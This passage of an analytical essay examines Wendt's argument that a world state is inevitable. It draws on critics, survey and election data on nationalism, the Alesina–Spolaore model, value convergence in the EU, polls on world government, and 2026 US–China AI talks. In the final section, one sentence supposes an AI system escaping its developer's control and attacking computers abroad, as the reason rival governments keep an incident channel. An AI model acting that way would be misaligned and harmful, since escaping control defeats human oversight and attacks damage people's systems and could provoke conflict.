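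In Wendt's theory, war plays a large part in bringing about a world state, even though that state would end war. He allows that at the first stage one state might conquer all the others. If it then recognized the conquered peoples as full subjects, it would become a stable world state without passing through the stages in between. He argues that if Germany and its allies had conquered the world in the Second World War, either their subjects would have broken away or the conquerors would have had to recognize them. He also suggests that the memory of a future disaster, such as a regional nuclear war, could help to unite humanity.

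The convergence route rules out both conquest and the threat of force. A great power that gave up its sovereignty because weaker states had acquired terrible weapons would be giving in, at least partly, to a threat. Wendt's route has a peaceful version, in which states learn from past wars and extend their alliances by agreement, but nothing in his theory makes it more likely than the violent versions. He does claim that the final state must rest on consent, because recognition given under duress is not really recognition.

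His historical evidence has a similar weakness. He cites an estimate by the anthropologist Robert Carneiro that the world had about 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today. Conquest and colonization caused much of that decline. When colonized peoples became free to choose in the twentieth century, most chose independence, and the number of states rose.

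Wendt counts the rise in the number of states as evidence for his theory. In 1945 most people lived in empires that did not recognize them as full subjects, and he thinks they had to win states of their own before they could freely join anything larger. That is plausible, since a union of former colonies and colonial powers would be hard to call voluntary if the colonies had never been able to refuse. But if mergers and break-ups both support the theory, we cannot test it by counting states. A better test would be whether nations that have been securely recognized for generations become more willing than new ones to share control over force.

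### Is a world state inevitable?

In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, the political scientist Vaughn Shannon (2005) accepts that a world state is possible but does not accept Wendt's claim that it is inevitable. Wendt helped to found constructivism, the school of international relations which holds that states' identities and interests depend on what people believe and do. If people make the international system, they could presumably also decide not to unite it. Shannon also thinks that talk of inevitability distracts from a more useful debate about the conditions that would make a world state possible.

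Wendt's reply appeared alongside the criticism. According to the summary of Shannon and Wendt's exchange (2005), he thinks his approach makes people more aware of how their daily actions help or hinder a world state, gives them hope of reaching one, and supports the belief that groups can decide their own fate. Wendt had already accepted in the original article that people affect how quickly a world state arrives and by what path. This does not fully answer Shannon, because people who can only speed up or delay an outcome have less freedom than people who can prevent it, and the benefits of believing in a world state do not show that one will come.

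An article on E-International Relations makes a related objection from path dependence, the tendency of early choices to make later alternatives harder to adopt. Countries that have built their armies, schools and pension systems around the nation may find merging harder with each generation, even if a merger would once have suited them. An unsatisfactory arrangement can therefore last because it is too hard to leave, contrary to Wendt's assumption that every arrangement short of a world state is unstable in the long run.

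A disaster might also stop the process altogether. Wendt says any step backwards will eventually lead to two steps forward, but this requires enough people and institutions to survive the step back. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) contrasts him with Deudney, who thinks states may tolerate their rivalry until it ends in a nuclear war from which humanity does not recover. Even a small annual risk adds up over Wendt's timescale. If the chance of such a war were 0.5% a year, a figure chosen for illustration, the chance of avoiding one for 150 years would be about 47%.

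#### One "we" or several

A more recent critic of Wendt draws on the political philosopher Michael Oakeshott, who distinguished two ways in which law can unite people. They may accept common rules without sharing a goal, as drivers obey the same traffic laws on their way to different places. Or they may unite to achieve some purpose, with law as a means to it. The critic argues that Wendt's world state is of the second kind, because it aims at a just world order, and that its members would fight over what a just order is.

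The critic's evidence comes from the United Nations Security Council. In 2016 Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping issued a joint declaration on international law that stressed the equality of sovereign states and opposed intervention in their internal affairs. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution calling on it to withdraw its troops from Ukraine. Later that year Putin and President Joe Biden used very similar language to defend incompatible positions. Both appealed to international rules as the foundation of world order, Biden to condemn the invasion and Putin to condemn what he saw as American dictation.

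This counts against the idea that states which talk of a common "we" are on the way to forming one. Each government was claiming the right to say who belonged to the international community and what its rules required. Mutual recognition would not settle that dispute, because two governments can regard each other as equals and both still want the final decision. This evidence doesn't refute Wendt, however, since he expects struggle and setbacks, and Putin's appeals to law may have been insincere.

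### When a nation wants to be first

Wendt relies mainly on Hegel's argument about the master and the slave to claim that equality is the only stable outcome. That argument shows at most that recognition from people one despises is unsatisfying. A chess champion gets freely given recognition as the best from players she respects. A nation that wants nations it respects to acknowledge it as the leading power wants something similar. Its wish is not self-defeating, but only one nation at a time can have it.

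This is the agent-relative goal "my country should lead" in another form. Wendt counts great-power status as a kind of thick recognition and grants that struggles for thick recognition never end. He thinks a world state needs only to make these struggles non-violent, as states do with the ambitions of their own citizens. That might work once a world state existed, but a government that hopes to lead the world has a strong reason not to help create one, because it would then be one member among many.

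Some groups may not be seeking recognition at all. Wendt describes al-Qaeda's campaign as a struggle to protect Islamic civilization from Western encroachment, and so as a kind of struggle for recognition. The political scientist Timothy Burns thinks followers of Hegel hear a demand for recognition in whatever militants say. In *What's Wrong With a World State* (2015), he points out that militant Islamists openly reject democracy and modern freedom. If they mean it, equal standing in a secular world state would not satisfy them, because they want everyone to obey a particular religious law.

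### Kant's fear of despotism

In *Perpetual Peace*, Kant blamed differences of language and religion for wars, but he also valued them because they kept peoples from merging under one ruler. He feared that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism". In the passage that Burns quotes, Kant writes that "laws always lose in vigor what government gains in extent", so that despotism would stifle the seeds of good and then collapse into anarchy. He regarded a world of independent states with no league between them as a state of war, but he preferred even that to a universal monarchy.

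*The Resurgent Idea of World Government* explains why a world tyranny could be worse than a national one. Other states can overthrow a national tyrant or shelter people who flee him, but the opponents of a world tyrant would have no foreign allies and nowhere to go.

Deudney answers that a world government would have no foreign enemies, so it could not plausibly use foreign threats to justify conscription, martial law and the suppression of dissent, as rulers often have. But rulers also use domestic enemies to justify such measures, and a world state would have some. Wendt expects a world state to treat organized violence against it as crime, and a region's attempt to leave by force would be an obvious case.

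Wendt replies that an unequal world empire would be unstable because its subjects would keep struggling for recognition. He adds that sovereign states already use power against foreigners, and may kill them, without being accountable to them. This is a fair criticism of the present system, but his reply is less reassuring about a world state. He accepts that unequal orders have lasted for long periods, and a world government would have better surveillance than any of them and no rivals to help its opponents.

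Burns also wants separate nations because he thinks people learn courage, honesty and devotion from the particular traditions of their family, tribe and nation. He thinks a world state would have to weaken these traditions to keep the peace, which would leave people with nothing to make sacrifices for. This objection applies more to the convergence route, where national traditions might fade, than to Wendt's minimal world state, which would leave culture to its members. Even so, many people evidently share Burns's attachment to national traditions, and a peaceful route needs their consent.

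### Has nationalism revived?

If nationalism is a demand for equal standing, it should fade in countries that have long had that standing. The United States and France have had secure sovereignty for generations, yet nationalist politicians have recently done well in both. Whether this amounts to a revival of nationalism depends on whether we measure people's attitudes, their votes or their governments' policies, which can move in different directions.

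In 2018 the political scientist Florian Bieber found no clear global rise in nationalism, although nationalist politics had gained ground in some countries. Newer evidence suggests he was right to distinguish the global trend from changes in individual countries.

#### Attitudes

The International Social Survey Programme, a network of national survey teams, asked about national identity in 1995, 2003, 2013 and 2023. Its questions cover pride in a country's achievements, what makes someone truly a member of the nation, and whether people should support their country even when it is wrong. In Britain, the share proud of the country's history fell from 86% in 2013 to 64% in 2023. The share who thought a person had to be born in Britain to be truly British fell from 74% to 55%. So the British became less nationalist on these questions during the decade they voted to leave the European Union.

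Pride can also depend on who is in power. In June 2025, as the US government was adopting a much more nationalist foreign policy, the polling company Gallup found that 58% of Americans were extremely or very proud to be American. This was then the lowest figure since Gallup began asking in 2001. The share was 92% among Republicans and 36% among Democrats.

A person can be proud of their nation and also feel attached to humanity. The World Values Survey has separate questions on national pride, closeness to one's country and closeness to the world, so someone can score high on all three. In a GlobeScan poll of 18 countries for the BBC in 2016, 51% saw themselves more as global citizens than as citizens of their own country. The figure was 71% in China, where the sample was urban, and 30% in Germany. Few observers would conclude that China was more willing than Germany to accept foreign authority.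 People may call themselves global citizens because they trade, travel or care about the climate, without wanting to share a government with anyone.

#### Votes

Nationalist parties have grown quickly in several countries, but not everywhere. The table gives their share of the national vote in parliamentary elections.

| Country | Party | Earlier election | Later election |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Germany | Alternative for Germany | 10.4% (2021) | 20.8% (2025) |
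| Austria | Freedom Party | 16.2% (2019) | 28.8% (2024) |
| Portugal | Chega | 7.2% (2022) | 22.8% (2025) |
| Netherlands | Party for Freedom | 23.5% (2023) | 16.7% (2025) |
| India | Bharatiya Janata Party | 37.4% (2019) | 36.6% (2024) |

A nationalist party can double its vote without anyone becoming more nationalist. People who always wanted less immigration may have voted for a conservative party until a new party made immigration its main issue, or until the conservatives disappointed them. Others vote for nationalists because of prices, housing or anger at the government. Britain may be an example. Reform UK, which campaigns against immigration, won 14.3% of the vote in 2024, although the public as a whole had come to put less weight on birth and history as marks of nationality.

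National feeling can also help parties that are not nationalist. In Canada's election of April 2025, the Liberals came from far behind to win after Donald Trump had imposed tariffs and talked of making Canada the fifty-first American state. Many Canadians rallied to their country by voting for a party that supports international cooperation, so counting votes for nationalist parties would miss their national feeling.

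Small changes in votes can also have large effects on power. The vote share of India's Bharatiya Janata Party fell by less than one percentage point between 2019 and 2024, but the party lost 63 seats and its majority. Control of government is what matters for a world decision-maker, and it may depend on the voting system as much as on the strength of national feeling.

#### Policy

The clearest change has been in American policy. In its National Security Strategy of late 2025, the Trump administration described the nation state as the world's fundamental political unit and said it was natural and just for all nations to put their own interests first. It promised to defend national sovereignty against intrusive transnational organizations.

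On returning to office in January 2025, Trump ordered withdrawal from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. That July his government announced that it would leave UNESCO, which it accused of a "globalist" agenda. In January 2026 he ordered withdrawal from 66 international organizations, 31 of them connected with the United Nations. Huxley had worried that some nations might leave UNESCO if it adopted a partisan philosophy. The Trump administration saw even UNESCO's general commitment to international development goals as partisan.

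AI is one of the subjects on which a singleton would most need authority. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay against. American officials thought the panel went beyond the United Nations' proper role, even though it can only assess evidence and cannot bind any government.

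China's government presents itself as a defender of the United Nations, and in July 2025 it proposed a new world organization for cooperation on AI. It also defends national sovereignty. In March 2023 Xi Jinping launched the Global Civilization Initiative, which calls on countries to respect the diversity of civilizations and not to impose their own values or models on others. It lists peace, justice, democracy and freedom among humanity's common values, but leaves each country to realize them in its own way. Countries could agree on this wording for a long time without their values becoming more alike.

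The two governments both say that nations should follow their own traditions and that outsiders should not impose a political system on them. This is a kind of convergence, but it works against a singleton, because they agree that nobody should be able to overrule them. It matches the second of Wendt's stages, in which states recognize each other's sovereignty and remain rivals.

Neither government applies the principle evenly. In its strategy, the United States claimed a special right to keep rival powers out of the Western Hemisphere and proposed encouraging opposition within Europe to European governments' course. In 2016, China rejected an international tribunal's ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. Both governments want more recognition than they give. If Wendt is right, this unequal recognition will eventually provoke so much resistance that it becomes too difficult to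 maintain. It could equally lead other countries to arm themselves and insist on their own sovereignty.

### A passing reaction or a lasting limit

American withdrawals have often been temporary. The United States left UNESCO in 1984, returned in 2003, left again in 2018 and returned in 2023, before announcing its latest departure. Trump also took steps to leave the World Health Organization and the Paris Agreement in his first term, and Biden reversed both in 2021. The present policy would look like a passing reaction if a later government rejoined most of these bodies and other countries had not left too, but like a lasting limit on convergence if governments of both parties stayed out or more countries left.

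Voting patterns could also help show whether support for nationalist parties will last. If support falls when immigration slows, when living standards improve, or after the parties have held office and disappointed people, it could be a reaction that passes within a decade or two. It is more likely to last if it stays high through good times as well as bad, and if young people who vote for these parties keep doing so as they age.

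Attitudes change slowly, so tracking them requires repeated surveys. If young British adults are less nationalist than their grandparents and stay that way, national identity should weaken as one generation replaces another. If they become more attached to their country with age, the difference between young and old is not evidence of a future decline. The four rounds of the International Social Survey Programme cover 28 years, which is long enough to follow people born in the same decade from youth into middle age.

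Even if the revival passed completely, the world would only return to something like that of 2010, which was not close to a singleton. The five permanent members of the Security Council had kept their vetoes since 1945. President Bill Clinton signed the treaty that created the International Criminal Court but never asked the Senate to approve it, and no later president has either. Governments that believed in international cooperation were still unwilling to let others decide when their soldiers could fight or face trial.

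This reluctance is more likely to be a lasting limit than any change since 2016. The most relevant survey question, which the International Social Survey Programme has asked in some rounds, is whether a country should follow the decisions of international organizations even when its own government disagrees. If people who take little pride in their nation also say no, weaker nationalism will not be enough to produce consent. Wendt accepts that control over force is the part of sovereignty that states seem least willing to give up, and the part that European Union members have done least to share.

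## Political union by consent: the European Union and support for a world government

States may give up control over force last, but some have given up other powers without a war. The members of the European Union have been doing so since the 1950s, and majorities in many countries tell pollsters they would accept a world government. Whether convergence of values could lead to larger or closer unions depends partly on how much people lose when they share a government with others who want different things.

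### When one state is better than ten

Alesina and Spolaore (1997), in *On the Number and Size of Nations*, modelled the trade-off involved in a country's size. A larger country spreads the expense of government over more taxpayers, but its people disagree more about what the government should do.

In the model, the world's people are spread evenly along a line of length 1. A person's position on the line represents what they want from government, so neighbours want similar things. Government is worth g to someone who gets exactly the policies they want. Each unit of distance between a person's wishes and the actual policies reduces that value by ga. Every state costs k to run, whatever its size.

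Suppose there are N states of equal size, each with its government in the middle of its stretch of the line. People are then 1/(4N) away from their government on average, and the total cost of distance and of running the states is

ga/(4N) + kN.

Adding states reduces the cost of distance but increases the cost of running them. The total is lowest when

N = √(ga/(4k)).

The best number of states is ten (√100) when ga/k is 400, and one when it is 4. If k stays the same, the cost of difference must fall a hundredfold for ten states to become one.

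| ga/k | Best number of states overall | Best number for a person at the end of the line |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 400 | 10 | 14 |
| 200 | 7 | 10 |
| 100 | 5 | 7 |
| 16 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 or 2 |

A person at the end of the line is always twice as far from their government as the average person but pays the same tax, so they would prefer smaller states. Alesina and Spolaore conclude that people who can choose their borders generally end up with more countries than is efficient, and that democratization leads to secessions. A conqueror could ignore the people at the ends of the line, but a union by consent has to win them over, perhaps by taxing them less.

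Value convergence would shorten the line. Halving the distance between people's wishes would have the same effect as halving a, and would reduce the best number of states only from ten to seven. Reducing it to one would take a hundredfold fall, far beyond anything that values surveys have recorded.

The ratio also falls if k rises. A new danger that each state had to guard against separately would make it more expensive to have many states. In principle, that danger could reduce the number of states from ten to one even if their values stayed just as far apart.

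Open trade has the opposite effect. Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg, in *Economic Integration and Political Disintegration*, point out that when countries restrict imports, a large country benefits from its large home market. Under free trade, a small country can sell to the whole world, so even a small linguistic or ethnic group can form an economically viable state. They report that the history of secessions and new states supports this. Trade might also make values more alike, so it could make political union easier but less worthwhile.

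### Whether members' values have converged

The European Union is the leading case of states pooling authority voluntarily. Its 27 members have agreed to common laws in many areas, including trade and competition, and 21 of them share a currency. Its founders expected closer ties to also lead Europeans to share more values.

The sociologist Plamen Akaliyski at first found that values within the European Union had converged. *United in diversity?* (Akaliyski 2019) measured the distance between pairs of countries on emancipative and secular values. The longer a country had belonged to the Union, the closer its values were to those of the founding members. New members had moved towards old ones since 1992, while countries outside the integration process had moved away. Differences in wealth did not explain the pattern.

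Alesina, Tabellini and Trebbi (2017), in *Is Europe an Optimal Political Area?*, found no convergence among western members, even as their economies became more integrated. Akaliyski later reached a similar conclusion for a wider group of members. Akaliyski, Welzel and Hien (2021), in *A community of shared values?*, scored countries from 0 to 100 on their support for values in the Union's treaty. Average support rose by about 7 points, but the average distance between members also grew, from 9.8 to about 11.9 points.

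| Study | Countries | Period | Values measured | Distance between members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *United in diversity?* | Members and candidates, compared with other countries | 1992–2011 | Emancipative and secular values | Fell between new and old members |
| Alesina and colleagues | The 15 members before 2004, and Norway | 1980–2009 | Religion, sexual morality, gender roles, the role of the state, trust and what children should learn | Rose by about 10% |
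| Akaliyski and colleagues | 19 members, including former communist countries | 1990–2017 | Personal freedom, autonomy, solidarity, ethnic tolerance, honesty, gender equality and democracy | Rose by about a fifth |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Much of the convergence in *United in diversity?* came from countries joining the Union, and Alesina and colleagues left those countries out. The later study by Akaliyski and colleagues included them, but it covered more values and ran for longer. Members may also have converged until about 2008 and diverged afterwards, which the later study would have missed because it compared only the beginning and end of the period.

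Differences in ethnic tolerance probably explain some of the later divergence. Survey interviewers asked people whether they would accept Muslims, immigrants or people of another race as neighbours. Between 1990 and 2017, tolerance fell by 27 points in Czechia and by more than 16 in Lithuania, Slovakia and Hungary, but rose by 15 in Slovenia. The last round of interviews followed the refugee crisis of 2015, which had divided eastern and western governments.

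On most other values, members moved in the same direction at different speeds. Protestant countries, which already gave most support to personal freedom and gender equality, also changed fastest, so the gap between members grew. Some of them had almost reached the top of the scale by 2017, so the true gap may be wider than the measured one. *Convergence of Political Values?* (Van Houwelingen, Akaliyski and colleagues, 2021) found a similar divergence on sexual and individual freedom in 18 members, but convergence on redistribution and cosmopolitan values. Support for cosmopolitan values did not rise, however, so this convergence did not make countries keener on a wider community.

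Although Alesina and colleagues report a 10% rise, their data are better evidence that western Europeans did not converge than that they grew apart. They randomly sampled 250 people from each of the 11 countries with complete data and measured the distance between every pair. Distance grew by about as much within countries as between them. When they used a formula that gives less weight to large disagreements, the results for 1980 and 2009 were nearly the same.

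#### Europeans differ mostly from their own compatriots

Alesina and colleagues found that coming from different countries added little to the disagreement between Europeans. On a scale from 0 to 1, they estimated that the average distance between two people with the same social and economic background was 0.52 if they came from the same country and 0.58 if they came from different ones. The method can detect larger differences, since it showed a much larger gap between Turks and citizens of the Union. Europeans also differed from each other no more than Americans did.

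The Alesina–Spolaore model is hard to apply to Europe. In the model, borders separate people who want different things, but France and Germany each contain most of the range of European opinion. If the two countries merged, most people's new fellow citizens would be scarcely more different from them than their present ones.

Judged on values alone, a united Europe should therefore be about as governable as a large member state. Alesina and colleagues think that language and national identity turn small differences in values into large political obstacles. If they are right, the parameter a in the model partly measures how much people dislike being outvoted by foreigners, even foreigners who agree with them about most things. Convergence of values might then do little to reduce it.

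### Which came first

The convergence route requires values to become similar before political union, but in Europe the decision to unite mostly came first. The coal and steel community of the 1950s joined France and West Germany within a few years of the Second World War. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister who proposed it, wanted to make another war between them "materially impossible" by putting their coal and steel under a common authority.

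Later enlargements followed a similar order. *United in diversity?* found that the distance between a country's values and those of the founders did not affect whether it became a member or a candidate. Former communist countries applied in the 1990s and mostly joined in 2004, and their values moved towards those of older members during and after that process. Candidates also converged between 2001 and 2008. Some convergence therefore came before membership, but after governments had decided to seek it.

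Countries had to become similar in other ways before they could join. The Union required candidates to have stable democratic institutions, the rule of law and a working market economy, and to adopt its existing body of law. Governments can meet such conditions faster than their citizens' values can change on matters such as divorce or obedience.

That does not prove that integration changed people's values, because a wish to be Western could have led countries both to apply for membership and to change their values. Akaliyski and Welzel think that many former communist countries already saw themselves as part of the West and took up emancipative values as a mark of belonging to it. Membership may not alter a country's relative cultural position either. *10 years' cultural variation of Croatia from pre to post accession* (2025) reports that Croatia's values changed over the decade around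 its entry in 2013, but that its relative position did not.

The Union has most clearly made its members more alike in areas where it has the power to make rules. Alesina and colleagues found that members' regulation of product markets converged, which was an explicit goal of the Union. But the quality of their public administration and legal systems diverged after 2000, as southern countries fell further behind northern ones. A common authority can evidently produce common rules among countries that are still not equally well governed.

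### Britain left and Norway never joined

In June 2016, 51.9% of British voters chose to leave the European Union, and Britain left in January 2020. British values were not especially unusual. Alesina and colleagues estimated from 2008–2009 surveys that the average distance in values between British people and other western Europeans was 0.59, compared with 0.61 for Ireland and Italy, which stayed.

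A people can share the Union's values and still decline to join it. Norwegians had the lowest average distance, at 0.55, but voted against membership in 1972 and 1994. Akaliyski and colleagues found that Norway, Switzerland and Iceland, all outside the Union, scored higher on the Union's values than its members did on average.

British Leave voters' stated reasons were mostly about who should decide. In Michael Ashcroft's referendum-day poll of more than 12,000 people, 49% of Leave voters said their main reason was the principle that decisions about the United Kingdom should be taken in the United Kingdom. A third named control over immigration and borders. Immigration may involve disagreements about values, but the principle of deciding at home would apply even if the EU and the British government wanted the same policies.

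Alesina and colleagues also found that people with typical European values were less afraid of integration, but only slightly. Moving someone from the average distance from those values to the smallest distance in the sample would reduce their fear of integration by about 6% of its average level.

The European Union differs from a singleton in that its members have a treaty right to leave, which Britain used after its citizens voted for Brexit. A singleton could not let a region leave with its army and make its own rules, so people who had joined by consent could later be kept in against their will.

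Britain has not rejoined the European Union, although public opinion has turned against leaving. In January 2025, YouGov found that 55% of Britons thought leaving had been wrong and 30% thought it had been right. Labour had won the 2024 election on a promise not to rejoin even the single market. Evidently, many voters who regretted leaving were still willing to support a party that would not reverse it.

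### The powers members have kept

In the spring 2025 Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey, 75% of people in the European Union said they felt they were EU citizens, the highest share in more than two decades. But in *Is Europe Ready for More Political Integration?*, a talk about the 2017 study, Tabellini described European identity as much weaker than national identities.

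Public support for common action has also exceeded what governments will accept. Alesina and colleagues cite a 2016 Eurobarometer survey in which 80% of respondents wanted more decisions on fighting terrorism to be made at the European level, and 71% wanted the same for migration from outside the EU. Yet member states still run their own police, intelligence services and armies.

The European Union makes many laws by qualified majority, which usually requires 55% of member states representing 65% of the population. A government can therefore be bound by a law it voted against, which makes the Union much closer to a common decision-maker than most international organizations. But decisions on tax, foreign policy and defence generally require unanimity. In December 2023, for example, Hungary alone blocked a €50 billion aid package for Ukraine, and gave way seven weeks later. The Union's budget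 is also small, at about 1% of its members' combined income, while the American federal government spends more than 20% of national income.

Even the Union's shared values are hard to enforce. They are legally binding, and Article 7 of the treaty allows governments to suspend the voting rights of a member that seriously violates them. But all the other members must first agree that it has done so, so two governments accused of violations can protect each other.

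EU members have sometimes pooled more power in an emergency. In 2020, after years of German and Dutch resistance to large-scale common borrowing, they agreed to borrow €750 billion together to recover from the pandemic. In terms of the model, they agreed because the danger had made acting separately worse for them, not because their values had suddenly converged.

A world union would also have no outsiders, whose presence may help build support for the European Union. Akaliyski and Welzel draw on social identity theory, which holds that people take pride in a group partly by comparing it with others. On this theory, Europeans can value freedom and equality as distinctively European because countries such as Russia and Turkey seem to differ. If the whole world shared these values, people could no longer take pride in them as distinctive of their own group.

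### What people say about a world government

Many theorists have assumed that most people would reject a world government. In *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (2024), the political scientists Ghassim and Pauli tested this assumption by surveying more than 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2017 and 2021. They randomly assigned people to different descriptions of a world government and asked how strongly they supported or opposed it, offering six possible answers with no neutral option.

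Some people read only about "a world government". Others read that it would be democratic, with elections or other ways for people everywhere to take part. Another group read that it would have "the right and the power" to deal with global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace, while national governments kept control of everything else. Another read that it would be both democratic and limited in this way. In 2021, some versions gave the coronavirus pandemic as the example of a global issue.

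| Description of the world government | Support, counting each country equally | Support, weighted by population |
|---|---:|---:|
| No details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Limited to global issues such as the pandemic | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues such as the pandemic | 72% | 74% |

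A world government described without details did not win majority support when countries were weighted equally, and majorities in 11 of the 17 countries opposed it. Respondents read randomly assigned descriptions, so the increase of about 20 points in support must come from the added details. The pandemic versions are harder to compare with the rest because only respondents in the ten countries surveyed in 2021 read them.

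The population-weighted figures depend heavily on China and India, which make up about two-thirds of the combined population but supplied only about 2,300 of the respondents. All the surveys were online, which in poorer countries leaves out many rural and less educated people. Ghassim and Pauli adjusted the samples for age, sex, region and, in most countries, education, but no adjustment can show what people without internet access would have said.

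Support for a democratic world government limited to global issues varied widely:

| Country | Support |
|---|---:|
| Egypt | 82% |
| Hungary | 75% |
| Turkey | 73% |
| Spain | 70% |
| France | 67% |
| United Kingdom | 64% |
| Argentina | 58% |
| Russia | 56% |
| United States | 45% |

The figures for Turkey and several other countries come from EJIL: Talk!'s *New Oxford/Dublin research*, a summary of the study. These countries' values differ widely, so a majority for world government does not seem to require agreement about religion or the family. People may support it because they hope to gain from it. Ghassim and Pauli found that support was generally higher in countries that were more populous, poorer, less free or less powerful. They suggest that citizens of weak countries may hope for more influence, and citizens of unfree countries for more rights.

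The United States was the only country where no version won a majority. Opposition ranged from 55% for the fullest version to 70% for a world government described without details. Ghassim and Pauli think this may be because Americans would lose the advantages of living in the leading power. These percentages exclude the roughly 31% of the American sample who skipped the question. If that share was the same for every version, only about 31% of all the Americans who read the fullest description supported it.

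American opinion on world government varies with the wording of the question and the circumstances. Ghassim and Pauli cite other surveys in which most Americans supported a "global democracy" with a world parliament, or an organization able to make binding decisions on global problems. In August 1946, a year after the atomic bombings of Japan, Gallup found that 54% of Americans wanted to turn the United Nations into a world government with control over all nations' armed forces, including America's. That proposal went further than any in the recent study. The Cold War soon made the idea look unrealistic.

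### What stated support leaves out

Respondents could agree with the proposal without giving anything up. They did not have to rank world government against jobs, prices or health care, or say whether it would change their vote. In Hungary, 75% of respondents supported it in 2021. The following April, Hungarians re-elected Viktor Orbán with a two-thirds majority in parliament, after he had spent years resisting the authority of the European Union. The British survey took place in March 2018, less than two years after a majority had voted to leave the European Union, a much weaker union than the one proposed.

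The study also did not ask whether people would obey a decision they disliked. A world government with "the right and the power" to deal with climate change might raise the price of fuel, but the study's description did not mention this. In late 2018, France's own elected government abandoned a fuel tax increase after weeks of protest. A better test would describe a specific decision, such as higher taxes to pay for foreign flood defences, and ask whether people would accept it if their country had voted against it.

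Governments may also ignore their citizens. Support for the fullest version averaged about 64% in free countries and about 74% in partly free or not free ones, where public opinion has less influence over policy. Amending the United Nations Charter requires ratification by all five permanent members of the Security Council. In the surveys, majorities in four of those members (China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom) supported a democratic world government, but none of the four governments has proposed one. In Oxford DPIR's *New research finds overwhelming worldwide public support for a democratic global government*, Ghassim accepted that there was "a long way to go" before such a government was possible.

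Opinion may also have changed since these surveys were done. The Russian and American ones date from 2019, and all the surveys came before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A war could make people more willing to accept a common authority that promised peace, or less willing to share one with an enemy.

### Talks between rivals about a common danger

Governments that reject any higher authority may still cooperate when they face the same danger. In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios, September 2026). The next exchange is due by November.

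An incident channel is useful even to governments that distrust each other. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and attacked computers in another country, that country's government might take it for a deliberate act of war. A quick warning could prevent retaliation, which would benefit both governments even if they disagreed about democracy or human rights. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 for a similar reason, after messages between their leaders had been slow to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis.

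The US government calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (The Express Tribune, September 2026). Soon after the summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (Associated Press, September 2026). The channel lets each government warn the other about a dangerous system, but doesn't let either force the other to switch it off.
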